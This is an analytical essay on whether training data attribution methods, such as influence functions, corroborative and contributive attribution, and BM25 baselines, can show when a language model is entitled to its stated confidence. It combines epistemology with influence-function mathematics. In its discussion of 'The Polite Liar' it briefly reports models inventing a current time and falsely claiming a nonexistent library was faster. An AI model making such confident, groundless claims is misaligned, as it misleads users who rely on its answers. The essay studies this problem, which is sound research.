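# Can training data attribution verify when a language model is entitled to be confident?

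## Confidence, calibration and the tracing of answers to training data

Training data attribution methods score the examples in a language model's training data by how much each one contributed to a particular output. Researchers built these methods to explain and repair models, for instance to find mislabelled examples or to work out why a model fails in an unfamiliar domain. Some have since applied them to the problem of misplaced confidence. Language models often answer factual questions in an assured tone even when the answer is wrong, and a reader may have little besides the tone to judge by. If attribution can identify the training examples behind an answer, it might also show whether the model's confidence is justified.

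Suppose someone asks a model for the diameter of the moon. The model answers "3,475 kilometres" and, when asked, gives a probability of 0.95 that this is correct. We can confirm the answer in an almanac, but that doesn't show whether the confidence was justified. The model may have produced the number because thousands of pages in its training data state it. Or it may have produced the number because figures of about that size tend to follow "diameter of" and the name of a moon. In that case the 0.95 was luck, and the model will also assign 0.95 to a wrong figure for some obscure moon of Uranus. What evidence could distinguish these two cases?

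### How training shapes an answer

A language model is a large numerical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in two phases.

In pretraining, the training program runs the model over a large corpus, much of it web text. The corpus for Apertus 1.0, an open model from a group of Swiss universities, had 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly,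 and shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Post-training continues the process on a smaller set of chosen material. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence in *Apertus 1.5*: example conversations, then problems whose answers a program can check, then pairs of better and worse replies. Much of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, while post-training contributes a good deal to its habit of answering questions in a helpful, assured tone. A tracing method that searches the data from only one phase can therefore miss part of what produced a confident answer.

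A researcher can compute a gradient for any text, including the model's own answer. If the gradient for a training page points in much the same direction as the gradient for "3,475 kilometres", a training step on that page would also have made the answer more probable. Influence functions build on this observation to estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

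### Token probability and stated confidence

"Confidence" can mean two numbers. One is token probability, the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. If the answer splits into three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, about 0.68. That figure depends on wording as well as on the fact, because the model splits probability between "3,475 kilometres" and alternatives such as "3,474.8 kilometres" and "about 3,500 kilometres".

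Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, either in words or as a number. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) obtains it with two prompts. One asks the question and requests only the answer. The other asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a bare number between 0.0 and 1.0. The model generates this number token by token, like everything else it writes, and nothing in the procedure forces a written "0.95" to agree with a token probability of 0.68 or with the facts.

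Most users see only the confidence a model states. Xia and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which stated confidence exceeded accuracy, and they suspect that training can teach a model to sound confident without teaching it when to do so.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

The usual test of confidence is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers. If a model gives ten answers with 80 percent confidence each, its confidence matches its accuracy when eight are right, and it is overconfident by 30 percentage points when only five are. Ten is a small sample, and a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about three times in ten. But it would get five or fewer right only about three times in a hundred, so a score of five is already a reason to suspect overconfidence. Real tests use hundreds or thousands of questions and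 group the answers by the confidence the model gave.

Calibration has two limitations as a test of whether a model is entitled to be confident in a particular answer. First, it describes a set of answers and doesn't assess any one of them. A model that gets 60 percent of a quiz right and assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Second, people can measure calibration only on questions with known answers. They then have to hope that it carries over to the questions they actually have, which is a large assumption when the new questions concern rarer facts.

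Attribution works on a single answer, and because it is based on where the answer came from, in principle it needs no answer key.

### What caused an answer and what backs it up

The word "attribution" has two meanings, and the proposal to check confidence with it depends on distinguishing them. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named them corroborative and contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, and researchers now use those names.

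Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports an output. It compares the two to check whether the output appears in the source word for word, paraphrases it, or follows logically from it. The source can be any document, inside or outside the training data.

Contributive attribution identifies the training data that caused an output by comparing the model with a counterfactual copy trained without the source. Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways to score the difference. Most existing methods measure how much the loss on the answer would change, while the alternative they propose tests whether the answer's meaning would change. The moon question is their running example. If leaving out a page turned "3,475 kilometers" into "At least 3,000 kilometers", the page contributed, because the original claim no longer follows from the new answer. If the answer became "3,475,000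 meters", the page did not contribute in this sense, however much the loss changed.

Leaving a document out is also only one possible change to the training data. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from changing the document's weight and from replacing the whole data mixture, and warn that an estimate for one kind of change does not apply to another.

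A document can support a model's answer without having caused it. A fact sheet on the moon that a space agency published last week may confirm the answer, but it cannot have influenced a model whose training ended last year. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), an account of influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters, includes an example of a passage that influenced an answer without supporting it. For a worked solution to a mathematical word problem in an 810-million-parameter model, a top-ranked training passage was unrelated to the problem except that both contained the word "clip". The method estimated that this passage helped produce the solution, but the passage is no evidence that the solution is correct. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the corresponding passage explained the reasoning for a similar problem. Influential passages may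 therefore be more likely to support the answer in larger models, but a few chosen examples, all from models before post-training, are not enough to establish this.

Neither kind of attribution is enough by itself to justify confidence. Worledge and colleagues note that the set of corroborating sources does not depend on the model. If one model recalls the moon's diameter and another guesses it correctly, both answers get the same citations, so corroboration can show that the answer is right but not that the model had grounds for it. Contribution is also insufficient, because a document can push a model towards an answer without containing any reason to believe it. Confidence in the moon answer requires training text that states the diameter and also made the model give it. Fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that state a fact the model has produced, involves both kinds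 of attribution.

Attribution scores are hard to interpret for the facts that have the most support. If ten thousand pages give the moon's diameter, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page's score is close to zero. A low score can mean that a page is irrelevant or that many other pages give the same fact.

### BM25, the search formula that attribution has to beat

A much cheaper way to look for support is to search the corpus for the words of the answer. The standard tool is BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, weighted by rarity. For a query *q* and a document *d* it adds up one term for each query word *t*:

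score(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, weights words by rarity. A common version gives about 6.9 to a word found in one document in a thousand and almost nothing to a word found in nearly all of them, so matching "moon" adds far more to the score than matching "the". The constant *k*₁ limits how much repetition raises the score, and *b* sets the penalty for length. With the usual values of 1.2 and 0.75, which Xia and colleagues also use, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length add not quite twice as much as one.

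BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, without using the model. It therefore returns the same documents whether the model recalled a fact or guessed it correctly, and it can rank a page that denies a claim beside one that asserts it. This makes it a useful baseline for gradient-based methods, which require more computation and should find something that a word search cannot. If a gradient-based method finds supporting text less often than BM25 does, its scores need some other justification.

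### Which models anyone can trace

Outsiders cannot trace the answers of the leading commercial models to training data because they do not have the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they disclose, and found that training data is among the subjects they are most opaque about. Xu and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest models with downloadable weights usually come without their training data.

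Downloadable weights are not a substitute. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases, with a search that closed at the end of August 2026. None of the 27 "open-weight" entries, which include Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral models, met the criterion for replicable training data. All 14 entries in the open-source group did:

- OLMo 1, 2 and 3
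- Pythia
- Apertus
- Marin 8B and 32B
- K2 and K2 V2, from the LLM360 project
- Amber
- BLOOM
- MAP-Neo
- GPT-NeoX
- Cerebras-GPT

The audit was based on documents rather than inspection of the corpora, so it shows what developers disclose but not whether a given download is complete. No entry in either group met a separate criterion on external access to data.

The list has grown since. Apertus 1.5, which has versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, comes with a public inventory of its training datasets, all of which anyone can download. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose data mixtures, training code and checkpoints are public. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*).

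Ai2's larger OLMo models (Olmo in the newer spelling) are the natural choice for testing attribution. Olmo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 (2025) released its full training set, the 5.9-trillion-token Dolma 3. Ai2 also offers a tracing tool for earlier models in the family, which searches a model's entire training data in real time for passages that match its output word for word (*OLMoTrace*, 2025). Such a match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer.

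This limits what outsiders can learn. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and some older fully open models are poorly suited to studying deserved confidence. The largest Pythia model, for example, scores at about chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could trace their own models' answers because they hold the training data, but everyone else would have to trust the results they reported.

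### The proposal

The proposal is to trace a confident answer to the training examples that contributed most to it, then check whether any of them supports the claim by stating or entailing it. If one does, the model is entitled to its confidence, or at least has some basis for it. If none does, a user should distrust the confidence, or a developer should penalise it during training so that the model learns to be less confident when it has less support.

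The argument needs five premises, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Someone can compute contribution scores over a corpus of trillions of tokens at a bearable cost.
2. The scores are faithful: they predict what happens when developers retrain the model on changed data.
3. The examples with the highest scores state the fact, and do not merely share its vocabulary or its form.
4. Support in the training data warrants confidence, even though a corpus can repeat a falsehood as readily as a truth.
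5. Users or developers can turn the result into a working check on answers, or into a penalty that makes stated confidence more honest and not just lower.

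## What would entitle a model to confidence

Experiments alone cannot settle the fourth premise, because it depends on what it means to deserve confidence. A model is entitled to its confidence in an answer when that confidence matches the support or checked reasoning the answer actually rests on. It can lack this entitlement because the support is too weak for the stated confidence. For example, a guess about an obscure moon of Uranus is acceptable at a stated probability of 0.1 but not at 0.95. It can also lack entitlement when good support exists but the answer doesn't rest on it.

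Being entitled to confidence is different from being right. A model that makes a lucky guess is right but not entitled to confidence. An answer based on reputable sources can be wrong even though the model was entitled to be confident in it, if the sources share an error that nobody had reason to suspect. Calibration doesn't establish entitlement either, because it describes a set of answers and cannot show which of them the model recalled and which it guessed.

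### What philosophers mean by the word

Philosophers use "entitlement" more narrowly, though not all in the same way. In the 2020 chapter *Entitlement*, Burge starts from warrant, the property that makes a belief good in the way knowledge requires. He calls warrant through reasons "justification" and warrant without reasons "entitlement". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* contrasts a detective who infers a suspect's guilt from fingerprints and a motive with a person who sees a red apple and believes it is there. The second person hasn't argued from premises, and a small child who couldn't construct an argument has the same warrant. According to Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (2020), beliefs with either kind of warrant come from the normal exercise of a competence that is reliable in normal conditions.

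Entitlement to confidence, as defined above, covers reasoned answers too, so it is closer to Burge's "warrant" than to his "entitlement". Burge sees "no epistemic good in forming a true belief by epistemically bad means", so a model earns no credit for a lucky guess. He also accepts that statistics can provide warrant. Someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a draw are red has warrant to believe the first ball will be red, although she may not know that it will be, even if she turns out to be right. Similarly, a model with such evidence is entitled to a confidence of 0.9, but not 0.99.

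Other accounts fit less well. Fred Dretske, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, held that people have a right to beliefs they cannot help forming, unless a responsible thinker who heeded the evidence against the belief would have avoided it. A language model cannot help producing its output, so without that exception the rule would entitle it to every answer. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, defends a warrant, requiring no evidence, for assumptions on which other beliefs depend, such as the existence of a material world. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) applies that idea to social bias in language models. The warrant does not cover a claim about the moon's diameter, which needs evidence.

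All these theories concern beliefs, and a language model may have none. The question still applies to its answers, because a reader takes "3,475 kilometres" as a claim and may act on it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. For the definition that requires justification, it names training data attribution as one possible source, along with written-out reasoning, citations and calibrated probabilities, but leaves open which of these are valid. Its formal condition is loose because it requires only that someone can obtain a rationale for the answer, possibly by an ad hoc method, and a model can usually produce a rationale for anything.

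### Having good evidence and using it

That condition lacks a link between the rationale and the answer. Epistemologists call this link the basing relation, and it connects a belief to the reasons for which a person holds it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, uses it to separate justified beliefs from merely justifiable ones. A belief is merely justifiable when a person has good enough reasons for it but doesn't hold it for those reasons. A model is in a similar position if it guesses the moon's diameter after training on ten thousand pages that state it.

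What causes a belief isn't always the believer's reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, who has some beliefs because of a brain lesion. Bobby has a reason, though a terrible one, while Jessie's lesion causes her beliefs without being her reason for them. Influence scores cannot distinguish these two kinds of case, so the proposal adds a separate check on whether the influential document supports the answer.

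The two checks together look like a definition of basing, and one philosophical theory of basing comes close to contributive attribution, which identifies what caused an output. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise the belief on losing the reason. Replacing "losing the reason" with "training without the document" turns this account into a leave-one-out test.

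The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* also recounts a counterexample to such tests from Alvin Plantinga. A man is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about the leg, but it isn't evidence for it. Something similar can happen in training, even with a document that does support the answer. A page that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres might raise the probability of that answer mainly by teaching the model that such questions call for a four-digit number and the word "kilometres". The page would pass both checks even though the model would still be guessing the digits.

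A finer experiment could separate the two routes. The experimenter would change 3,475 to 3,275 wherever the training data gives the diameter, instead of removing the page, and then retrain the model to see whether its answer changes to match. This resembles Kevin McCain's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. The experiment would be extremely expensive at the scale of a commercial model, and a score for a whole document cannot replace it.

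Redundant evidence, such as the ten thousand pages on the moon's diameter, causes the opposite error. Epistemologists compare it to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which stays up without the middle leg and would also stay up on that leg alone. A test has to remove the pages as a group to detect that kind of basis.

A further difficulty is that the model no longer has the pages it was trained on. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but cannot say where they learned it. Alvin Goldman holds that such a belief can stay justified by the reasons that first produced it. A rival explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the person can argue that the belief feels certain and that such feelings have been reliable before. The first explanation favours attribution, which recovers the forgotten source, while the second favours calibration,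 which measures the track record of confident answers. If the second is right, a model could be entitled to a confident answer that nobody can trace to a source, provided its confidence had been reliable on questions of the same narrow kind.

Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal what its beliefs rest on. Some philosophers hold that a belief rests on whatever the believer takes to be a good reason for it. The standard objection is that a cult member could accept, on his leader's word, that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, without his other beliefs actually resting on it. Language models give some grounds for similar caution. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model chose compiler settings to speed up computer programs and explained what each change would do. Its choices improved performance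 72 percent of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41 percent of the time. When it tuned the training of neural networks, the pattern reversed, with 60 percent of its choices helping and 90 percent of its explanations matching. The experiment covered only two tasks and one model, and some of the improvements were tiny (1.3 percent at best on one program), but the results are still a reason not to accept a model's account of its grounds as evidence of what they were.

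### "The Polite Liar"

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches language models to state more confidence than their grounds allow. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. DeVilling argues that people prefer fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound sure whether or not it has evidence. He writes that in RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training doesn't directly reward an answer for being true. He takes this idea of indifference to truth from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who must keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is.

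The claim of total indifference is too strong. Human raters sometimes notice errors, and developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding only correct answers. Total indifference would also mean that confidence doesn't respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested this by giving models different kinds of evidence along with a question. Confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence was true and relevant, and both fell when it was irrelevant. When the evidence conflicted, the responses were inconsistent. The models therefore seem to respond to evidence, but unreliably. However, evidence in a prompt is much easier to use than evidence in the training data.

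DeVilling acknowledges that he offers no new data, and his examples vary in strength. In the strongest, a model told a user it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to a clock. In another, a model wrote code for FastJSON, a software library that doesn't exist. The user had called the library "hypothetical", so writing the code was reasonable, but the model was wrong to add that the library was faster than the standard one. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to doctors' answers. As he notes, the study didn't assess accuracy separately, so it cannot show that evaluators favored style over accuracy. None of his evidence compares the same model before and after RLHF, which would be necessary to support his causal claim.

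DeVilling's argument about calibration is more useful. A model could assign 70 percent to each of 50 trivia answers and get 35 right, but word every reply as "The answer is X". Its hidden probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader would see only certainty. DeVilling concludes that the remedy is humbler wording, not better calibration metrics. But an evaluator could treat a flat assertion as a stated confidence near 100 percent, and an ordinary calibration test would then show a gap of about 30 points. The humble model he describes, which asserts answers above 90 percent and hedges below that, would close the gap. It still might not be entitled to its confidence, because its wording follows its internal probability, which may have no basis.

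To connect confidence with evidence, DeVilling proposes a ratio:

Φ = expected confidence / expected evidence support

A Φ near 1 means that the wording is in proportion to the evidence, and a Φ far above 1 marks "polite overreach". He suggests estimating confidence from hedges and qualifiers, and support from overlap with retrieved sources or closeness to the training data, but concedes that measuring support is still an open problem. The ratio is also unreliable when support is low. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, a guess stated at 0.1 with support of 0.01 has a Φ of 10, while a claim stated at 0.9 with support of 0.45 has a Φ of 2. The ratio ranks the guess as worse, although the claim is much more likely to mislead someone. Subtracting support from confidence would rank them correctly, giving 0.09 for the guess and 0.45 for the claim. Neither measure would detect a model that had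 plenty of support available but didn't use it, because overlap with a source doesn't show that the model based its answer on that source.

### Hard cases

Tracing ought to handle lucky guesses best. If a model correctly guesses the diameter of an obscure moon, and one page in its training data happens to give the figure, a word search would find that page and make the answer look well supported. Accurate influence scores would rank the page low and pages about other moons high, which is right because the model was guessing. Lucky guesses are most likely for facts that appear rarely in the training data, where errors are also more common, so tracing would be most valuable there.

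A model is also clearly not entitled to confidence when an irrelevant document causes its true answer. In Anthropic's study of influence functions, the top-ranked training passage for a mathematical problem shared only the word "clip" with it. That passage no more supports the model's solution than the lesion supports Jessie's beliefs. But the top-ranked document is only one of many influences. The model may also have learned the relevant arithmetic from a hundred thousand pages with small scores, and its answer would then have a good basis that the ranking didn't show.

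It is harder to judge whether a model is entitled to confidence in a popular falsehood. Suppose a thousand pages state that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, the model repeats the claim with 0.95 confidence, and tracing finds influential documents that state it outright. Burge allows that a warranted belief can be false, and a reader who had seen only those pages might be blameless. But warrant also requires a competence that tends towards truth, and repeating common claims is a poor way to reach the truth on subjects that attract myths. The training data probably also contains corrections, which are evidence against the claim, but a check that looks only for supporting pages will miss them. Popular falsehoods also complicate DeVilling's use of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. He cites confident errors on it as assertion without grounds,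 but many of those errors may have abundant but bad grounds in the training text.

Copies of a source don't add evidence for a claim the way independent sources do. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a source is three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One source raises the probability to 0.75. Three independent sources multiply the odds by 27 and raise it to 0.96. A thousand copies of one source leave it at 0.75, because each copy would exist whether the original was right or wrong. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's description of memory and testimony as processes that can preserve a claim but add "no force to a justification or entitlement". The same is true of copying a web page. Training doesn't automatically discount copies, since each one in the training data can further raise the probability the model assigns to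 the claim.

Training data can't contain a report of an event that happens after the data ends. A model that names the winner of a later election with 0.95 confidence is therefore forecasting, and it is entitled to that confidence only if the forecast is that strong. Comparing the election date with the training cutoff shows this more easily than tracing does. But an old astronomical table can entail the date of a future eclipse, and a model with a search tool may have a report of the election in its prompt, where a search of the training data won't find it. Facts that have changed are a harder problem. When asked who leads a country, a model may name someone who left office last month. Thousands of pages that were accurate when written support that answer and caused it, so the model was once entitled to its confidence but no longer is.

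Finally, some correct answers do not appear in any document. Few pages, if any, state that 48,317 and 26,495 add up to 74,812, but a model is entitled to be confident in that total if it does the addition correctly or checks it with a calculator. The most influential documents may show how to add without containing the total. Experiments on reasoning questions address this possibility.

A recent result in mathematics illustrates the same point on a larger scale. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and an algorithm runs in linear time if its work grows in proportion to the network's size. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that a linear-time method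 using random choices already existed and the best method without them came very close to linear time, but closing the gap had been a major open problem for decades. He quotes the authors' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra. The authors verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

Tracing the algorithm to training data would presumably lead to papers on earlier spanning-tree methods. None of them could contain the result, and some would list the problem as open, so a rule that requires a supporting document would classify a correct theorem as unfounded. Confidence in the theorem comes from checking the proof, wherever the idea came from, because a reason can come to sustain a belief that something else first produced. If a model had stated 0.99 confidence in the algorithm before anyone checked it, later checking by others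 would not justify that earlier number. The model would have needed to check the algorithm itself or have a strong record on arguments of that kind.

Mathematicians have good reason to insist on checking proofs. In 2019, Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum computers, that turned out to be fallacious. He recalled this in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, when a model proved the conjecture. A computer can also do the checking, by verifying each step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to certain problems, came with a Lean certificate. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human appeared to have understood the proof yet. A certificate can entitle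 people to confidence in a theorem before they understand why it holds.

### Which cases threaten which premise

The hard cases threaten different premises of the proposal.

1. **Computing the scores.** An answer drawn from a search tool threatens this premise, because its support is in the prompt and outside the corpus. So does an answer whose tone comes from post-training data that the developer hasn't released.
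2. **Faithfulness.** The verdict on the lucky guess depends on this. If scores are noisy, they may credit the guess to a page that the model made no use of, and tracing then loses its advantage over a word search. A thousand copies cause a different problem, since even a faithful score for one copy reveals nothing about removing them all.
3. **Content of the top examples.** The irrelevant document is the plain counterexample. Sums and new proofs also fail here, though their confidence may be deserved.
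4. **Warrant.** Popular falsehoods, repeated copies and outdated facts all threaten this premise, even with perfect influence scores. So does the page that supports the answer but taught the model only its format.
5. **Use as a check or penalty.** Here the danger comes from correct answers that no document states. A penalty on untraceable confidence would teach a model to hedge about arithmetic it had done properly and proofs it had checked.

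How much the failures matter depends on the kind of test someone wants. The cases under the fourth premise rule out a sufficient test, which would pass only answers that are entitled to their confidence. A necessary test would pass every entitled answer, so failing it would prove that the confidence was undeserved. The sum and the spanning-tree algorithm rule out this kind of test too, at least for questions in general.

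Tracing could still meet the weaker requirement of providing evidence. Suppose it found a supporting document for 80 percent of entitled answers and 20 percent of the others. If half of a model's confident answers were entitled, an answer with a supporting document would have an 80 percent chance of being entitled, and one without would have a 20 percent chance. For a better model, with 90 percent of its confident answers entitled, an answer without a supporting document would still have a 69 percent chance of being entitled. A user might sensibly look up such an answer, but a developer who penalised all of them would mostly be penalising confidence that the model deserved.

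Attribution is more likely to verify confidence if the test covers only facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as a minor painter's date of birth. Without a search tool, a model's answer has to come from the training text or from a guess. If the attribution scores were faithful and a search that allowed for redundant copies found no influential page with the date, high confidence would be very hard to defend. Finding a supporting page would be weaker evidence in favor of confidence, because the page could be wrong.

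## What an influence function measures and what it costs to compute

Retraining a model without each page in turn would show what every page contributed to an answer, but for a corpus of a billion pages that would take a billion training runs. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) cites a project that did something similar with very small models, training three million image classifiers on random subsets of one dataset. Training a large language model that many times would be prohibitively expensive.

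Influence functions use an already trained model to estimate the result of retraining. They come from 1970s statistics, and researchers brought them to deep learning in 2017, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the research behind Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter examples. The proposal's first premise depends on how much computation these estimates require.

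### The formula

Let *θ* be all the model's parameters and ℓᵢ(*θ*) the loss on training page *i*. In the ideal case, training ends at the *θ* that minimizes the total loss, Σ ℓᵢ(*θ*). The derivation takes four steps.

1. Add a small extra weight *ε* to one page, *m*. The total loss becomes Σ ℓᵢ(*θ*) + *ε*ℓₘ(*θ*). Setting *ε* to −1 removes the page, and setting it to 1 adds a second copy.

2. At the lowest point of the total loss, the slope is zero in every direction. If ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes for all the parameters, then Σ ∇ℓᵢ(*θ*) + *ε*∇ℓₘ(*θ*) = 0.

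3. When *ε* moves slightly away from zero, the parameters have to shift to keep that sum at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to *ε* gives *H* × d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇ℓₘ = 0, and therefore

   d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹∇ℓₘ

4. The shift in the parameters changes the loss on the answer, ℓₐ, by

   dℓₐ/d*ε* = −∇ℓₐ · *H*⁻¹∇ℓₘ

   where the dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the products.

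*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around the trained parameters. One page can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because the rest of the training data holds them in place there. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for this.

A negative result in the last step means that more weight on the page would lower the loss on the answer, making the answer more likely. Many tools reverse the sign because this is easy to misread. Grosse and colleagues measure the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is the loss with its sign reversed, so in their work a positive score means that the page makes the answer more likely.

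According to Grosse and colleagues, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the page would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means that it would multiply the probability by about 1.1. In the eight examples they plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1, so they concluded that the model had learned these answers from many pages together. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of the sequences they scanned accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Someone who reads only the ten highest-scoring pages may therefore miss much of the text that influenced the answer.

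### A model that answers by counting

A toy model shows how these scores relate to the amount of support. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" by counting documents. If *k* of *n* relevant documents say "Paris", it gives Paris the probability *p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no documents, *p* is 0.5, and it stays below 1 however many documents agree.

With a single document that says "Paris", *p* is 2/3, or 0.667. Removing the document lowers *p* to 0.5, a drop of 0.167. If the document has weight *w*, then *p* = (*w* + 1)/(*w* + 2). The influence score is the slope of this curve at *w* = 1, where 1/(*w* + 2)² is 0.111. The score underestimates the drop because the curve gets steeper as *w* falls.

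The general formula gives the same number. This model minimises the loss −(*k* + 1) log *p* − (*n* − *k* + 1) log(1 − *p*). At *p* = 2/3, the document's gradient is −1.5 and the curvature is 13.5, and dividing 1.5 by 13.5 gives 0.111. With a thousand agreeing documents, each document's gradient is about −1, but the curvature is about a million.

| Documents, all saying "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" | Actual drop without one document | Score of one document | Actual drop without any documents | Sum of all scores |
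|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

The lone document's score is more than 100,000 times as large as the score of each of the thousand. A large score can therefore mean that an answer has little support, while a lack of large scores can mean that it has abundant support or none. A rule that trusted confident answers only when they had high scores would often trust answers with little support and distrust answers with plenty.

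Adding up the scores for the thousand documents doesn't solve the problem, because the sum predicts a drop in *p* of 0.001, about 500 times too small. Each score describes the effect of a small change to the full dataset, where *p* barely moves. Removing 990 of the documents still leaves *p* at 0.917, and most of the drop comes from removing the last ten.

A document that disagrees has a much larger effect. If one more document contains "Lyon" instead of "Paris", its score is about −0.001, which is 500 times larger in magnitude than the 0.000002 for each "Paris" document. This could help with popular falsehoods, because a rare correction might stand out as a large negative score. But Grosse and colleagues looked only at positive scores, and a check that does the same would discard the correction.

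When a language model is already nearly certain of a fact, it has little left to learn from pages that state it, so their gradients are small. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, suspect that this affects facts mentioned at least 10,000 times in the training data, because a model may learn them early and their gradients may have faded by the end of training. Influence scores are therefore better for choosing which pages to read than for measuring how much support an answer has.

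### When training does not end at a minimum

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single lowest point of the loss. In a language model, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and *H* has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting.

Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with *G* + *λI*. *G*, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates *H* by treating the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a positive number that adds curvature in every direction, which guarantees that *G* + *λI* has an inverse.

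With this replacement, the score no longer approximates the effect of retraining the model from the start. It approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one page better or worse, with a penalty for moving its parameters or its other outputs far from where they were. A page that mattered early in training because it helped the model form a concept that later pages relied on could therefore get little credit. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss effects of this kind. On Goldman's view of forgotten evidence, an entitlement check would need to recover this missing history, among other things.

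### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 8 billion parameters, *H* has 64 billion billion entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 128 million terabytes, so every practical method has to avoid storing the full matrix.

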